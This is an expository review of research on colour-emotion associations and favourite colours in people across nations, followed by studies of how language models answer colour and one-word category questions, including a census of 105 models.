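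### Measuring departures from the shared pattern

Some associations differed by country. Chinese participants associated white with sadness as well as relief, and Greek participants associated purple with sadness. Jonauskaite and colleagues suggest this is because people in China commonly wear white to funerals and Greeks sometimes wear dark purple in mourning. Nigerians associated red with fear as well as love and anger. Egyptians, unlike everyone else, did not associate yellow with joy.

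A survey of China alone would have shown that people connect white with both relief and sadness, but not that the link with relief is common around the world and the link with sadness is unusual. To find what is peculiar to one nation, person or model, researchers therefore have to estimate the shared pattern first and then measure departures from it.

Subtracting the average isn't quite enough, because some groups choose more emotions overall. Finns, Lithuanians and New Zealanders were more likely than average to connect any colour with any emotion, and Azerbaijanis and Egyptians were less likely. Suppose 30% of people in one nation make a certain link, compared with 20% elsewhere. If people in that nation choose every emotion about ten points more often, the difference isn't specific to that colour. Part of Egypt's missing link between yellow and joy could also come from a general reluctance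 to choose emotions. That reluctance can't fully explain Egypt's results, though, because adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere doesn't change a correlation, and Egypt's correlation was the lowest of all.

National patterns are also fairly weak in individuals. Jonauskaite and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's nation from their 240 ratings. It was correct for 34.4% of people, whereas always choosing Azerbaijan, the largest group, would have been correct for 9.7%. It correctly classified 81% of Nigerians but only 7% of Spaniards, whose nation was closest to the average. It classified British participants as American (14%) more often than as British (8%).

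Each person took the survey only once, and only a retest like Mackenzie's could show whether individuals have lasting colour associations of their own.

### Neighbours, languages and translations

Nations with related languages gave more similar answers, and so did nations that were close together. Jonauskaite and colleagues used a published measure of how distantly related two languages are, and the distance in kilometres between the places where most of each population lives. Together these two measures explained about 15% of the variation in similarity between pairs of nations. The language measure explained 14% by itself, and geographic distance explained 2%.

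People who speak the same language share idioms and stories, and neighbours often share customs, history and weather. Weather may matter because, in an earlier study by the same group, how strongly people linked yellow with joy depended on how much sunshine they got.

Some of the similarity between nations that share a language may also come from the wording of the questionnaire. French and Swiss participants answered in the same language, so they presumably read the same emotion words, whereas Dutch and Azerbaijani participants read translations that may not have matched exactly.

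A common language doesn't guarantee similar answers. Similarity between two nations was scored from 0 to 1, based on how often the classifier confused them. The United Kingdom scored 0.80 with the United States but about 0.05 with Nigeria, even though the Nigerian participants took the survey in English.

Where no translation of the emotion words existed, one bilingual person translated them and another, who had not seen the originals, translated them back so that the survey team could look for discrepancies. Collaborators translated the rest of the survey without this check. Back-translation catches wrong words, but it can miss differences in how people use the right ones. According to Tham and colleagues, English has 11 basic colour terms, the ones all competent speakers use consistently, while Mandarin has nine and lacks *orange* and *brown*. Mandarin speakers can still name those colours,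 but the categories may be less familiar to them than to English speakers.

Emotion words raise the same problem. In a study that Tham and colleagues review, Americans associated envy with black, green and red, Russians with black, purple and yellow, and Germans with yellow. Comparing these answers can't show whether the groups think about colour differently or whether their words for envy have slightly different meanings.

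### Colour words and colour patches

Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?*, gave the emotion task to 78 people using colour words and to 54 others using colour patches. The first group had to imagine each colour, while everyone in the second group saw the same shades. The two groups' patterns of answers correlated at .82 overall. Purple was the exception, at −.23, perhaps because the patch was not the purple that readers had in mind.

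*The stability of colour-emotion associations across colour presentation modes and experimental settings* reports newer experiments that found even closer agreement. The patterns for colour words and colour patches, in the laboratory and online, all correlated at .92 to .95. The lowest correlation for any single colour was .815, for black.

People who see colours differently also give many of the same answers. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, at least half of the colour-blind participants and at least half of the others linked red with love and anger, yellow with joy, and brown with disgust. Much of what a colour survey measures therefore seems to be people's idea of a colour, which they can learn from language as well as from sight. This makes it reasonable to ask a language model about colour words, but it also limits what the answers show,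 since someone who connects the word *red* with anger may not feel angry when looking at something red.

### How long does a favourite colour last?

People who agree about what a colour means can still disagree about whether they like it. In the 30-nation survey, men's and women's colour associations correlated at .987. Yet women tend to like pink more than men.

One theory is that people like a colour to the extent that they like the things they associate with it, such as clear skies for blue or rotting food for dark yellow. If so, someone's favourite colour should stay much the same as long as their experiences and tastes do, but shift a little when different things are on their mind.

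A group's favourite colour is very stable. RNZ (2022), the New Zealand broadcaster, describes a crayon maker's poll in which a standard blue came first, as it did again seven years later. As with word association norms, the group's favourite could stay the same even if many individuals changed their minds.

In *Preferences for Pink and Blue*, Wong and Hines showed 126 British parents pairs of cards, one pink and one blue, and counted how often each parent preferred the pink one, then repeated the test six to eight months later. The two scores correlated at .65 for mothers and .84 for fathers, though there were only 13 fathers. Only 99 parents came back. Wong and Hines included statistical estimates of the missing scores, which may have made the preferences look more stable than they were.

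By contrast, the parents' toddlers, who were 20 to 40 months old at the start, showed little stability in their individual preferences. Their scores, which combined cards with a choice between pink and blue toys, correlated between the two occasions at −.06 for boys and .16 for girls. As a group, the girls chose pink 64% of the time at first and 70% later, but a girl's first score barely predicted her second. Noise in the test can't fully explain these low correlations. The card and toy scores correlated with each other at .39 and .52 on the two occasions, so the combined score could have had a retest correlation of up to about .6 if the preferences had been perfectly stable. Some parents remarked that their child's colour choice seemed to follow the latest favourite toy.

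Adults' colour preferences also change with their surroundings. Schloss and Heck (2017), in *Seasonal Changes in Color Preferences Are Linked to Variations in Environmental Colors*, had 22 people at an American university rate 37 colours in nine sessions over 11 weeks of autumn. The researchers also collected fallen leaves and identified which of the 37 colours matched them. Liking for the leaf colours rose until about week eight, around when the real leaves were brightest, and then declined. Liking for the other colours did not change significantly. The rise was larger among people who had a stronger liking for autumn things such as hayrides and Halloween (r = .49).

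Even these 22 people were unusually consistent, because Schloss and Heck had excluded five others whose two sets of ratings within the first session correlated at .70 or less. But a change in ratings need not change a person's favourite colour. The leaf colours included dark yellows that people generally dislike, but not the blues that people generally like.

In *The Manchester Color Wheel*, 23 people answered a questionnaire about which colours they associated with a positive or negative mood, then repeated it two weeks later. They gave the same answer 88% of the time for positive colours and 91% of the time for negative colours. These figures may overstate how stable the associations are. Each person gave 38 answers about positive colours, and if each answer was a yes or no, someone who picked five colours at random both times would give the same answer about 77% of the time.

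None of these studies asked adults to name their favourite colour twice, months apart. The closest evidence is the parents' choices between pink and blue, which suggest that adult colour preferences are moderately stable over half a year.

### Favourite colour and personality

In *What Does Your Favourite Colour Say About Your Personality?*, Jonauskaite, Thalmayer and colleagues tested popular claims about favourite colours and personality. They chose six websites (three in English, two in French and one in German) that described people's personalities by favourite colour. They listed the words each site used and matched them to published lists of adjectives for six broad traits: conscientiousness, honesty, agreeableness, resilience, extraversion and openness. For example, *sociable* counts towards extraversion.

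They generally kept a claim only if most of the sites covering that colour made it. They dropped contradictory claims, such as those about blue, whose fans were supposedly both conservative and intellectual. They also dropped claims about colours that fewer than ten participants chose, which left eleven predictions.

After exclusions, the participants were 323 first-year psychology students in Switzerland, mostly women. Each typed their favourite colour, sorted it into one of 13 categories, and filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire. The most common favourites were blue (22%), red (15%) and black (12%). In the results below, a positive difference means that people who chose the colour scored higher on the trait than everyone else, as the websites predicted.

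| Favourite colour | Predicted to be high in | People choosing it | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | extraversion | 49 | −0.08 |
| Orange | extraversion | 14 | −0.08 |
| Yellow | extraversion | 28 | −0.05 |
| Green | agreeableness | 28 | −0.12 |
| Turquoise | agreeableness | 22 | −0.26 |
| Turquoise | extraversion | 22 | 0.24 |
| Turquoise | openness | 22 | −0.43 |
| Pink | agreeableness | 20 | −0.54 |
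| Pink | extraversion | 20 | −0.17 |
| White | conscientiousness | 11 | 0.47 |
| White | openness | 11 | 0.16 |

Eight of the 11 differences were in the opposite direction to the websites' predictions. Only the link between white and conscientiousness was statistically significant before correction for the number of tests, and it was not significant afterwards. One such uncorrected result is unsurprising in 11 tests. Jonauskaite and colleagues also looked for links that the websites had not predicted, but favourite colour did not significantly predict any of the six traits.

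The study is better at ruling out strong links than weak ones. For red, the 95% interval runs from −0.38 to 0.23 standard deviations, so red fans are unlikely to be much more extraverted than other people. For white, which had 11 fans, the interval runs from −0.13 to 1.07 and rules out very little. But the websites claim to describe individual readers, which would require large differences.

Favourite colours are easy to ask about and reasonably stable in adults, but they reveal very little about these traits. Instability does not explain this well. If the mothers' retest correlation of .65 is a fair guide to reliability, a colour preference could still correlate with a trait at up to about .8.

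Jonauskaite and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did find links between personality and colour preference. In these studies, people chose among colour patches or ranked them instead of naming a favourite. In *Personality and gender-schemata contributions to colour preferences*, more neurotic people liked blue less and red and purple more. In the other, by He and colleagues, more anxious people liked grey more. The findings don't match each other well, although the studies also used different colours and questionnaires. *Examining the Lüscher Color Test* (1994) checked a commercial test that claims to read personality from how people rank eight coloured cards. Among 98 people, those who favoured red and yellow were no more extraverted than those who favoured blue and green, contrary to the claim of the test's inventor.

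Asking people which colour matches their mood may be more informative than asking for their favourite. *The Manchester Color Wheel* also compared healthy, anxious and depressed people. Both the anxious and the depressed groups most often chose a shade of blue as their favourite. But when asked which colour matched their mood, both groups most often chose greys, and they chose a certain yellow much less often than healthy people did.

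## Colour associations and favourite colours in language models

The 30-nation survey couldn't show whether individuals have colour associations of their own, because each person answered only once. Two other experiments asked every participant twice, one with real people and one with 150 simulated people per language model.

### Asking everyone twice

In *Shades of confusion*, Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) showed people a word and 88 colour chips and asked them to click the colour they most associated with the word. The words ranged from concrete, like *lemon*, to abstract, like *fairness*. Each of the 485 participants did this for 40 words and then repeated the same 40.

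They measured the distance between two colours by how different the colours look. The eye can't distinguish colours less than one unit apart, while extremely different colours are nearly 100 units apart. For each word, they compared the average distance between one person's two choices with the average distance between different people's choices.

If everyone draws from the same spread of colours, the two averages are equal. If each person has one fixed colour, the first average is zero. The gap between them therefore separates sampling noise from individuality, as in Mackenzie's comparison of students with random pairs.

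Real people fell between these extremes. The more people disagreed with each other about a word's colour, the more their own two choices for it tended to differ (r = .81). This suggests that each person has a range of colour associations for a word rather than one fixed colour. But a person's two choices were closer together than two strangers' choices, so people also had associations of their own. Memory may have made people slightly more consistent, since they made both choices in the same session, although dozens of other words usually came in between.

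### 150 subjects from one model

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, adapted the experiment for ten openly available models. They simulated 150 subjects with each model and asked each subject twice, for each of 199 words, for "the HEX code of the color you most associate with the word". Hex codes are the six-digit codes that web pages use for colours (#0000FF is pure blue).

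In one version, the experimenters gave all the subjects the same prompt and raised the temperature to as much as 2. In another, they put a different text before the question for each subject. The text was a description of a person (race, gender, home town, age and occupation), a sentence from an unrelated Wikipedia article, or such a sentence with its words scrambled.

They scored how heterogeneous the subjects were for each word w with the formula

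d(w) = (1/S) Σₛ |Wₛ − Bₛ| / √2.

S is the number of subjects, Wₛ is the distance between subject s's two colours, and Bₛ is the average distance between different subjects' colours. Dividing the gap between Wₛ and Bₛ by √2 gives the distance from the line W = B on a graph of W against B. Averaged over words, real people scored 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units. No model reached this score in any setting.

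In the regression, adding text before the question raised the score by 0.294 and raising the temperature increased it by 0.093. Both effects are tiny compared with the human score. Unrelated and scrambled sentences raised it more than descriptions of people did, so the effect of the added text had little to do with simulating someone's identity.

Murthy and colleagues also compared aligned models, which are trained on preferences expressed by people or by other models, with unaligned versions. Alignment lowered the score by 0.495. The evidence is fairly thin, because two of the unaligned models gave too few valid colour codes to include, which left three complete pairs, and the Gemma pair was an exception when the temperature varied. Aligned models also showed less diversity in a separate task, in which they judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

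The formula counts some sampling noise as heterogeneity because it takes the absolute gap for each subject before averaging. Suppose every subject picks one of two colours, 50 units apart, with equal probability. A subject's two picks are either 0 or 50 units apart, while picks from different subjects are 25 units apart on average. Every subject has a gap of 25, so the score is 25/√2, or about 17.7, which is above the human score even though the subjects are identical. Averaging the distances within subjects first would correctly give a gap of zero.

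The main result holds despite this weakness. Murthy and colleagues also plotted the average distances for each word, and in every setting the models' points lie near the line where the distances within and between subjects are equal. The human points lie clearly on one side of it. So nearly all the variation in the models' answers was sampling noise.

The smaller effects are less certain. When all the subjects have the same prompt, each "subject" is only a pair of draws from one distribution. Raising the temperature spreads out the draws but can't give the subjects different associations, so the increase of 0.093 is probably noise that the formula counts. The decrease after alignment could have a similar cause, because the formula would have less noise to count if aligned models repeat themselves more.

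### What is a simulated subject?

All 150 simulated subjects share the same parameters, so they can differ only in their prompts and random draws. Each has a one-sentence description in place of the lifetime of experience that shapes a real participant's response to the word *fairness*. A simulated subject's score therefore depends on how much that sentence changes the model's answers.

Low heterogeneity is a failure for researchers who want to replace survey participants with a model, but closer to a success for those studying the model itself. A model's association of *jealousy* with green is stable, for example, if it appears both when the prompt describes a nurse in Ohio and when it contains a scrambled sentence about a river.

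Even if simulated subjects varied a lot, that wouldn't prove that they resemble individual people either. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked each one 15 attitude questions that the real participant had answered. The attributes explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. In the simulated answers, the variation produced by these attributes equalled 47% of the total human variation for GPT-5-mini and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

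When Suchecki and Florès ran GPT-5-mini repeatedly with the same description of a person, its answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people who share the same attributes. These simulated respondents would look heterogeneous on the colour measure, because their answers differ far more between descriptions than between runs of the same description. But the model's answers correlated at .55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same attributes and at only .26 with the actual person's answers, so it was giving a typical answer for each description.

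### Newer tests

Murthy and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 and early 2024. The closest newer experiment on colours is in Salim and Mueller's *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (2026), which gave three OpenAI models 43 personality profiles, each with low, average or high levels of five broad traits. For every profile, each model produced 30 colours for each of six concepts: banana, strawberry, carrot, serendipity, serenity and chaos.

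In GPT-4.1-mini, profiles whose personalities differed more also produced colours that differed more. This held for all six concepts, though the correlations were only .12 to .21. It held for two concepts in GPT-5-mini and for none in GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over concepts, the profile explained 23% of the variation in hue within GPT-4.1-mini, 5% within GPT-4o-mini and 3% within GPT-5-mini.

With samples of this size, profiles that had no effect would appear to explain about 3%, so GPT-5-mini's figure is about what chance would produce. That model has no temperature setting, so Salim and Mueller varied its answers by asking for interpretations such as "vivid" or "metaphorical", and its results aren't fully comparable with the others. Still, whether a description changes a model's colour associations seems to depend a good deal on the model, even among models from one company.

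Simulated people also vary too little in other tasks. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), 929 simulated participants held only 19 combinations of beliefs about where security was deployed, compared with 340 in the human data. Extra training on human answers raised the number to at least 200, so this uniformity can be reduced. Raising the temperature works less well. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that simulated groups of writers produced less varied metaphors than every human group, and that higher temperatures increased variety only by making the metaphors less fluent.

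The effect of post-training probably differs between model families. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares ten answers to each of 200 questions. Answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into an average of 9.3 clusters per question, while those from the post-trained version fell into only 3.6. Post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B averaged 7.3 and 7.9 clusters. The paper compared these two with Qwen's base version instead of their own, so it isn't clear how much post-training reduced the variety of their answers.

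### How human are the associations?

In Murthy and colleagues' data, the models often gave familiar colour associations, such as green for *jealousy*, gold for *fame* and red for *tomato*. People chose a wide range of colours for abstract words such as *optimism*, while the models chose a handful. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the models rely on common phrases like "green with jealousy", whereas people may also have associations that they rarely write down.

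Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly each of 70 concepts goes with each of 71 colours. The correlation between its ratings and people's average ratings was .67 for the average concept and ranged from .08 to .93 across concepts. Ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at .93, so GPT-4 missed a good deal of the associations people share.

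The prompt told GPT-4 that it was an expert on colour-concept associations. Its answers may therefore describe what it has learned about people's associations. It could do this well and still give quite different colours if asked for its own associations.

Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, compared the words that language models and people associate with colours. More than 12,000 Japanese participants matched each of 17 colours to one of ten words in categories such as taste, emotion and landscape. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the colours as images, chose the participants' most popular word about 50% of the time on the median question. An older GPT-3 model was close to the 10% expected by chance.

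People don't agree with each other much on these questions either. The median entropy of human answers was about 1.9 nats, compared with 2.3 if all ten words were equally popular. At that entropy, the most popular word can have at most about 45% of the answers. GPT-4o, at 50%, may therefore match the popular answer at least as often as a typical participant does. The newer models' answers were also more concentrated than people's, much like Qwen's *sand* for *beach*.

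### Ten models choose blue

Word associations have at least partly conventional answers, so a model can show more of its own tendencies when it picks a colour with no cue. In a preprint on Zenodo, Bajaj reports 4,000 colour choices by ten models, five from American developers and five from Chinese ones. The models chose from ten colours, given as hex codes in half of the trials and as names in the other half.

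| | Colours as hex codes | Colours as names |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of blue | 67.2% | 91.8% |
| Colours that no model ever chose | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Entropy at temperature 0 | 1.72 bits | 0.51 bits |

An even choice among the ten colours would give blue 10% of the time. The models' preference for blue became stronger when colour codes were replaced with names. It should have weakened if the main cause were that blue codes are especially common in the web pages that models learn from. The models' choices seem to depend more on what they have learned about the word *blue* than on how often particular codes appear.

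Bajaj also tested whether Chinese models would prefer red, a colour of luck and celebration in China. When prompted in Chinese, they chose it only 3.85% of the time, less often than random choice would. Differences between American and Chinese models were generally small. A later section covers favourite-colour questions in four languages.

Because the models agree, choosing blue does little to distinguish any particular one. If each of the ten models supplied a tenth of the trials with names, at least nine of them must have chosen blue more than half the time to produce the 91.8% average. Blue is therefore not a stable default, however often a model repeats it, just as *cheese* is not one for *cheddar*.

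The order of the options also mattered. Models chose the first colour in the list 14.1% of the time instead of 10%. If the order was random, models would reach that rate by taking the first option in about one trial in 22 and ignoring the order in the rest. This effect is far too small to explain the preference for blue.

Position matters much more when the options are about equally good. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two colours was better for a child's room. They used four sets of colours, from ideal to harsh, and presented each pair in both orders. At temperature 0, each model chose one position at least 98% of the time within each set. A researcher who asked in only one order could have mistaken this for a stable colour preference.

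Raising the temperature can reveal a preference hidden by the order of the options. Yin and colleagues give an example in which colour A is worth 5 to a model, colour B is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. With no randomness, the first colour always wins, so A and B each win half the time across the two orders. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first colour's value, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Across both orders, B now wins 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

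Yin and colleagues call a preference robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and still favours it at temperature 1. They call it fragile if the model's pick depends on the order at temperature 0, but it favours one option overall at temperature 1. If it favours neither option even at temperature 1, they call the model indifferent. None of their 12 combinations of model and colour set showed a robust preference, and eight showed a fragile one.

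These models were small and are now old, but an option's position also affects newer models' choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured option C regardless of its content. Open questions avoid this problem because they have no list of options.

### Preference, popularity or mode collapse?

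In an informal test in the last week of 2024, about a dozen chat models answered an open question about their favourite colour, put in nearly 30 wordings, with a hex code. Shades of blue were the most common answers, and the code for indigo was the most common single answer. One Gemini model tended towards teal and sea green, and Claude 3 Opus often gave pure blue. Llama 3.2 90B was the only model to answer black, and it did so for almost every wording.

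The test usually sampled each wording only a few times and mostly recorded which colours came up, not how often, so many apparent effects of wording could be sampling noise. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave orange-red for one wording and indigo for the same wording with three exclamation marks in front, but it would take more samples to tell whether the punctuation mattered. Some models also refused to answer certain wordings on the grounds that they had no preferences, and the results exclude those refusals.

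The results led to an argument about whether the answers showed preferences or mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few of the many reasonable answers, usually because training has concentrated its probabilities on them. The case for mode collapse was that the answers were suspiciously uniform. The models could choose from nearly 17 million hex codes but kept returning to a handful, and they rarely gave the pinks, reds and whites that many people like. Most models also had no single favourite that they gave every time.

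The opposing view was that repetition was to be expected, because the question was about a favourite colour, not a random one. Blue is also the most common favourite among people.

Comparing the variety of a model's answers with the variety of people's gives only weak evidence of mode collapse, because it again compares one respondent with a population. But when many models favour the same few colours, it is hard to interpret those colours as each model's own preference. A better test would be to ask the same models for a random colour as well. If a model answers indigo just as often to that question, indigo is its usual answer when asked for a colour, and the word "favourite" doesn't affect how often it gives that answer.

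A model might also give blue because it is the popular answer in the text it learned from. Far fewer than 91.8% of people name blue, so popularity could explain that figure only if something also sharpened the probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives blue a probability of 30% and nine other colours about 7.8% each. Halving the temperature raises blue to 62%, and halving it again raises blue to 96%. Post-training could have a similar effect even if the temperature stays at 1. A model's strong preference for blue can therefore come from a mild preference among people, without anything specific to the model.

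The tone of the prompt can also influence the answer. In separate trials, most models chose black when a prompt that mentioned no colours made them talk like a supervillain. Asking which colour "resonates" with a model may favour moody indigo for the same reason. If tone explains an answer, rewording the question in a neutral or cheerful tone should change it.

Neither popularity nor tone explains Llama's choice of black very well. Black is not the most popular favourite among people, and Llama gave it for plain requests as well as dramatic ones. It switched to blue and green when asked to imagine "some really really nice color". Black is a plausible stable default when Llama is asked for its favourite, but the test counted too few answers to estimate black's modal share. It also did not check whether Llama favours black when choosing colours for something else, such as a poster or a web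 page, as one would expect if the answer reflected a broader preference.

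## One-word answers from 105 models

The evidence that Llama prefers black comes from one question, with too few answers to show how often it gives that answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models 96 questions, eight times each. A typical question is "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The others ask for tools, cheeses, philosophers, virtues and so on, except for one, which is just "Pick a word". Psychologists call this task category production when they give it to people. It is free association with a narrower cue, since the category limits which answers make sense.

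The models come from more than 20 developers and range in age from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Parikh asked each question in a new conversation with no other instructions, at a requested temperature of 1. He reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting them. Some of the data comes from an earlier version of the census in July 2026, which covered 31 of the questions and 44 of the models, with each question asked four times per model. The rest dates from September and early October. The full dataset has 78,348 usable answers.

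Because every answer is a single word, two answers either match or don't, and nobody has to judge how similar they are. Plurals and spelling variants count as the same word. If a model replies with a whole sentence, only the last word counts.

### Scoring an answer

Parikh measures how unusual an answer is by its surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The probability comes from the answers of all the other models:

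s(a) = −log₂ [(c + 1) / (N + V)].

Here c is the number of times the other models gave answer a to the question, and N is the total number of answers they gave. As with the nations in the colour survey, a model isn't compared with its own answers. V is the number of different answers, including any from the model being scored. The added one prevents a word that no other model gave from having zero probability and infinite surprisal.

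Suppose five other models have each named a cheese four times, and their 20 answers are 15 *cheddar*, four *gouda* and one *brie*. If the model being scored answers *gouda*, then c is 4, N is 20 and V is 3. The probability is 5/23, or about 0.22, and the surprisal is 2.2 bits. *Cheddar* would score 0.5 bits. *Feta*, which none of the other models gave, would raise V to 4 and score −log₂(1/24), or 4.6 bits.

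A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. In the real data, the other models supply about 800 answers per question, so a word that no other model gave scores nearly ten bits, and a modest number of such words can account for most of the average. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, has the highest score in the census at 5.30 bits. About three of those bits come from the 32% of its answers that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid, such as the mineral *pectolite*. Most of the others were outside the category, such as *barometer* for a type of weather, so part of Phi-4's high score comes from wrong answers.

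### How far the models agree

*Oak* made up 95% of all answers to "Name a tree". *Hammer* had the same share among tools, and *rose* and *carrot* each had 92% in their categories. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and its median share across all categories was 58%. Agreement was lowest for virtues, where *honesty* led with 23%.

When models could choose any word, 372 of their 816 answers (46%) were *serendipity*. The next most common were *apple* with 44 and *ephemeral* with 30.

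Models answered "Name a color" with *blue* about 81% of the time, so models that name blue as their favourite may largely be giving their usual answer to any request for a colour.

The agreement was stronger among models from major developers, so small or obscure models don't explain it. The 87 models from the major American, Chinese and enterprise developers had an average modal share of 64%, compared with 56% for the other 18. They gave *serendipity* 49% of the time, compared with 28%.

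Like any group norm, these pooled shares don't show how consistent each model is. But across the census, most models averaged fewer than two different answers per question over eight runs. Most of the remaining variety therefore comes from differences between models, which may have answers of their own.

### Common words do not explain the winners

Parikh tested whether models give the word that appears most often in the text they learned from, using a published list of word frequencies compiled from several large collections of text. Of all the answers that any model gave in a category, the one with the highest frequency on the list was the models' top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. *Potato* is about three times as common in text as *carrot*, yet it accounted for just four of 828 vegetable answers. *Serendipity* ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 different words that models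 picked.

Frequency does have some influence. Within categories, more frequent words tended to be more common answers, with an average rank correlation of .30. But the top answers got an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% they would get if models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency.

The test was even biased in favour of frequency, because it left out common words that no model gave and counted every use of a word, including uses of *orange* for the colour.

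Typicality may explain more. In *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) asked British participants to rate how good an example of its category each word was. The words rated as better examples also tended to be the ones other people named first, though the correlation was only moderate. A carrot is arguably a better example of a vegetable than a potato. It's harder to see how *serendipity* could be a typical word, and a later section looks at the stage of training where it appears.

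### What people say first

Parikh compared the models with American norms from about 2004, for which undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. More than 600 people answered for each category, and Parikh used only the first word on each list. Six of the 20 shared categories were worded differently in the norms, so 44 of the models answered those six again with the wording people had seen.

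| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| *Oak* as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| *Orange* as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| *Tomato* as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations and countries. For occupations, *doctor* made up about a third of the answers from both groups. For countries, two thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A model has no home country to name, so this difference is probably weak evidence of how varied its associations are.

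Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, so that each model and each person counted once. In the 14 categories with a full set of human answers, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's.

Models and people had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories. This counts against the explanation that the models are uniform because they learned people's preferences and training sharpened them. Sharpening a distribution makes its top answer more common but doesn't replace it. Still, 92% of the models' votes were for words that at least one person had also given.

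Some of the mismatch could be due to when and where the people lived. Banks and Connell report that American answers for types of dance changed between 1969 and 2004, from *waltz*, *frug*, *twist* and *foxtrot* to *ballet*, *tango*, *salsa* and *hip hop*. The two sets of dance norms correlated at only .05, while those for colours correlated at more than .90. Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, collected lists from 1,011 Australian adults, whose most common first answers for fruit were *apple* and *banana*. The models' most common answer is also *apple*, but their second is *mango*.

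### Would another census give the same scores?

A model's score would say little about the model if it depended heavily on which categories were on the list, so Parikh split the categories into two random halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings. The median correlation across 50 splits was .87. Each half has only 48 categories, and the standard correction for using half the list, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of .93 for all 96.

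A model that names unusual trees tends to name unusual tools and flowers too. The typicality scores of Fitzpatrick's teenagers were similarly stable. In both cases the score measures how conventional the respondent is, so two models with identical scores may give entirely different unusual answers.

The ranking also hardly depends on the mix of models. The census includes 16 GPT models, for example, which might make each other look conventional. When Parikh scored every model only against models from other families, the new ranking correlated with the original at .993.

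Dropping the instruction to reply with one word made more difference. The most common answers mostly stayed the same, with *oak* still leading at 95%. But when models were ranked by how unusual their answers were, the new ranking correlated with the original at only .58, so how conventional a model is depends partly on the form of the question. Answers that were names changed most. When asked for one word, models named Picasso as a painter 59% of the time, but in free replies the most common painter was Vincent van Gogh.

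To check for drift, Parikh compared the July answers with the autumn ones for the 41 early models that were still available. The comparison used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two probability distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no answers in common. The average divergence over the 31 questions was 0.031 bits. Two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028 bits, so almost all of the apparent change was sampling noise. The remaining 0.003 bits is about the divergence from one answer to a two-way question moving from 60% to 66%. The top answer changed for only two questions, from *sapphire* to *diamond* for gemstones and from *ant* to *butterfly* for insects.

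However, these tables pool answers across models, so changes in different models could cancel out, as they did among Mackenzie's students. The result shows that the models' combined answers barely changed in three months, but it doesn't show that each model kept its own answers.

### Stable defaults and broad sampling

Models can get similar scores for different reasons. In the cheese example, a model that always answers *gouda* scores 2.2 bits. A model that answers *cheddar* slightly more than half the time and *brie* otherwise scores about 2.0 bits, even though its most common answer matches the other models'. Only the first model has a stable default. The second samples broadly, so it often gives an answer other than its most likely one.

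Temperature can separate the two, because at temperature 0 a model should give only its most likely answer. Parikh repeated all the questions at that setting and scored the answers against the original pool. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in the rerun, and Hermes 4 70B fell by 1.85 bits. Both belong to a group of models that developers outside the main product lines adapted from openly available ones, in some cases to play characters. These models had looked original mostly because they sampled broadly. Phi-4 fell by 1.98 bits but still had the highest score, at 3.32, so many of its most likely answers are unusual too.

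This test doesn't work for every model, because the temperature setting appeared to have no effect on 47 of the 105 routes through OpenRouter, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Parikh counted the setting as working if the number of different answers divided by the number of runs fell by at least 0.05. A model like Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged only 1.2 different answers in eight runs, could hardly have fallen that far, so the setting may have worked on a few of the 47 without being detected. Where it had no effect, the rerun only repeated the same test.

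Parikh therefore also calculated a score that works at any temperature. It uses only each model's most frequent answer to each question.

| Model | Score from all answers | Different answers per question in eight runs | Score from most frequent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 3.10 | 3.4 | 1.98 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 4.0 | 1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 1.6 | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.08 |

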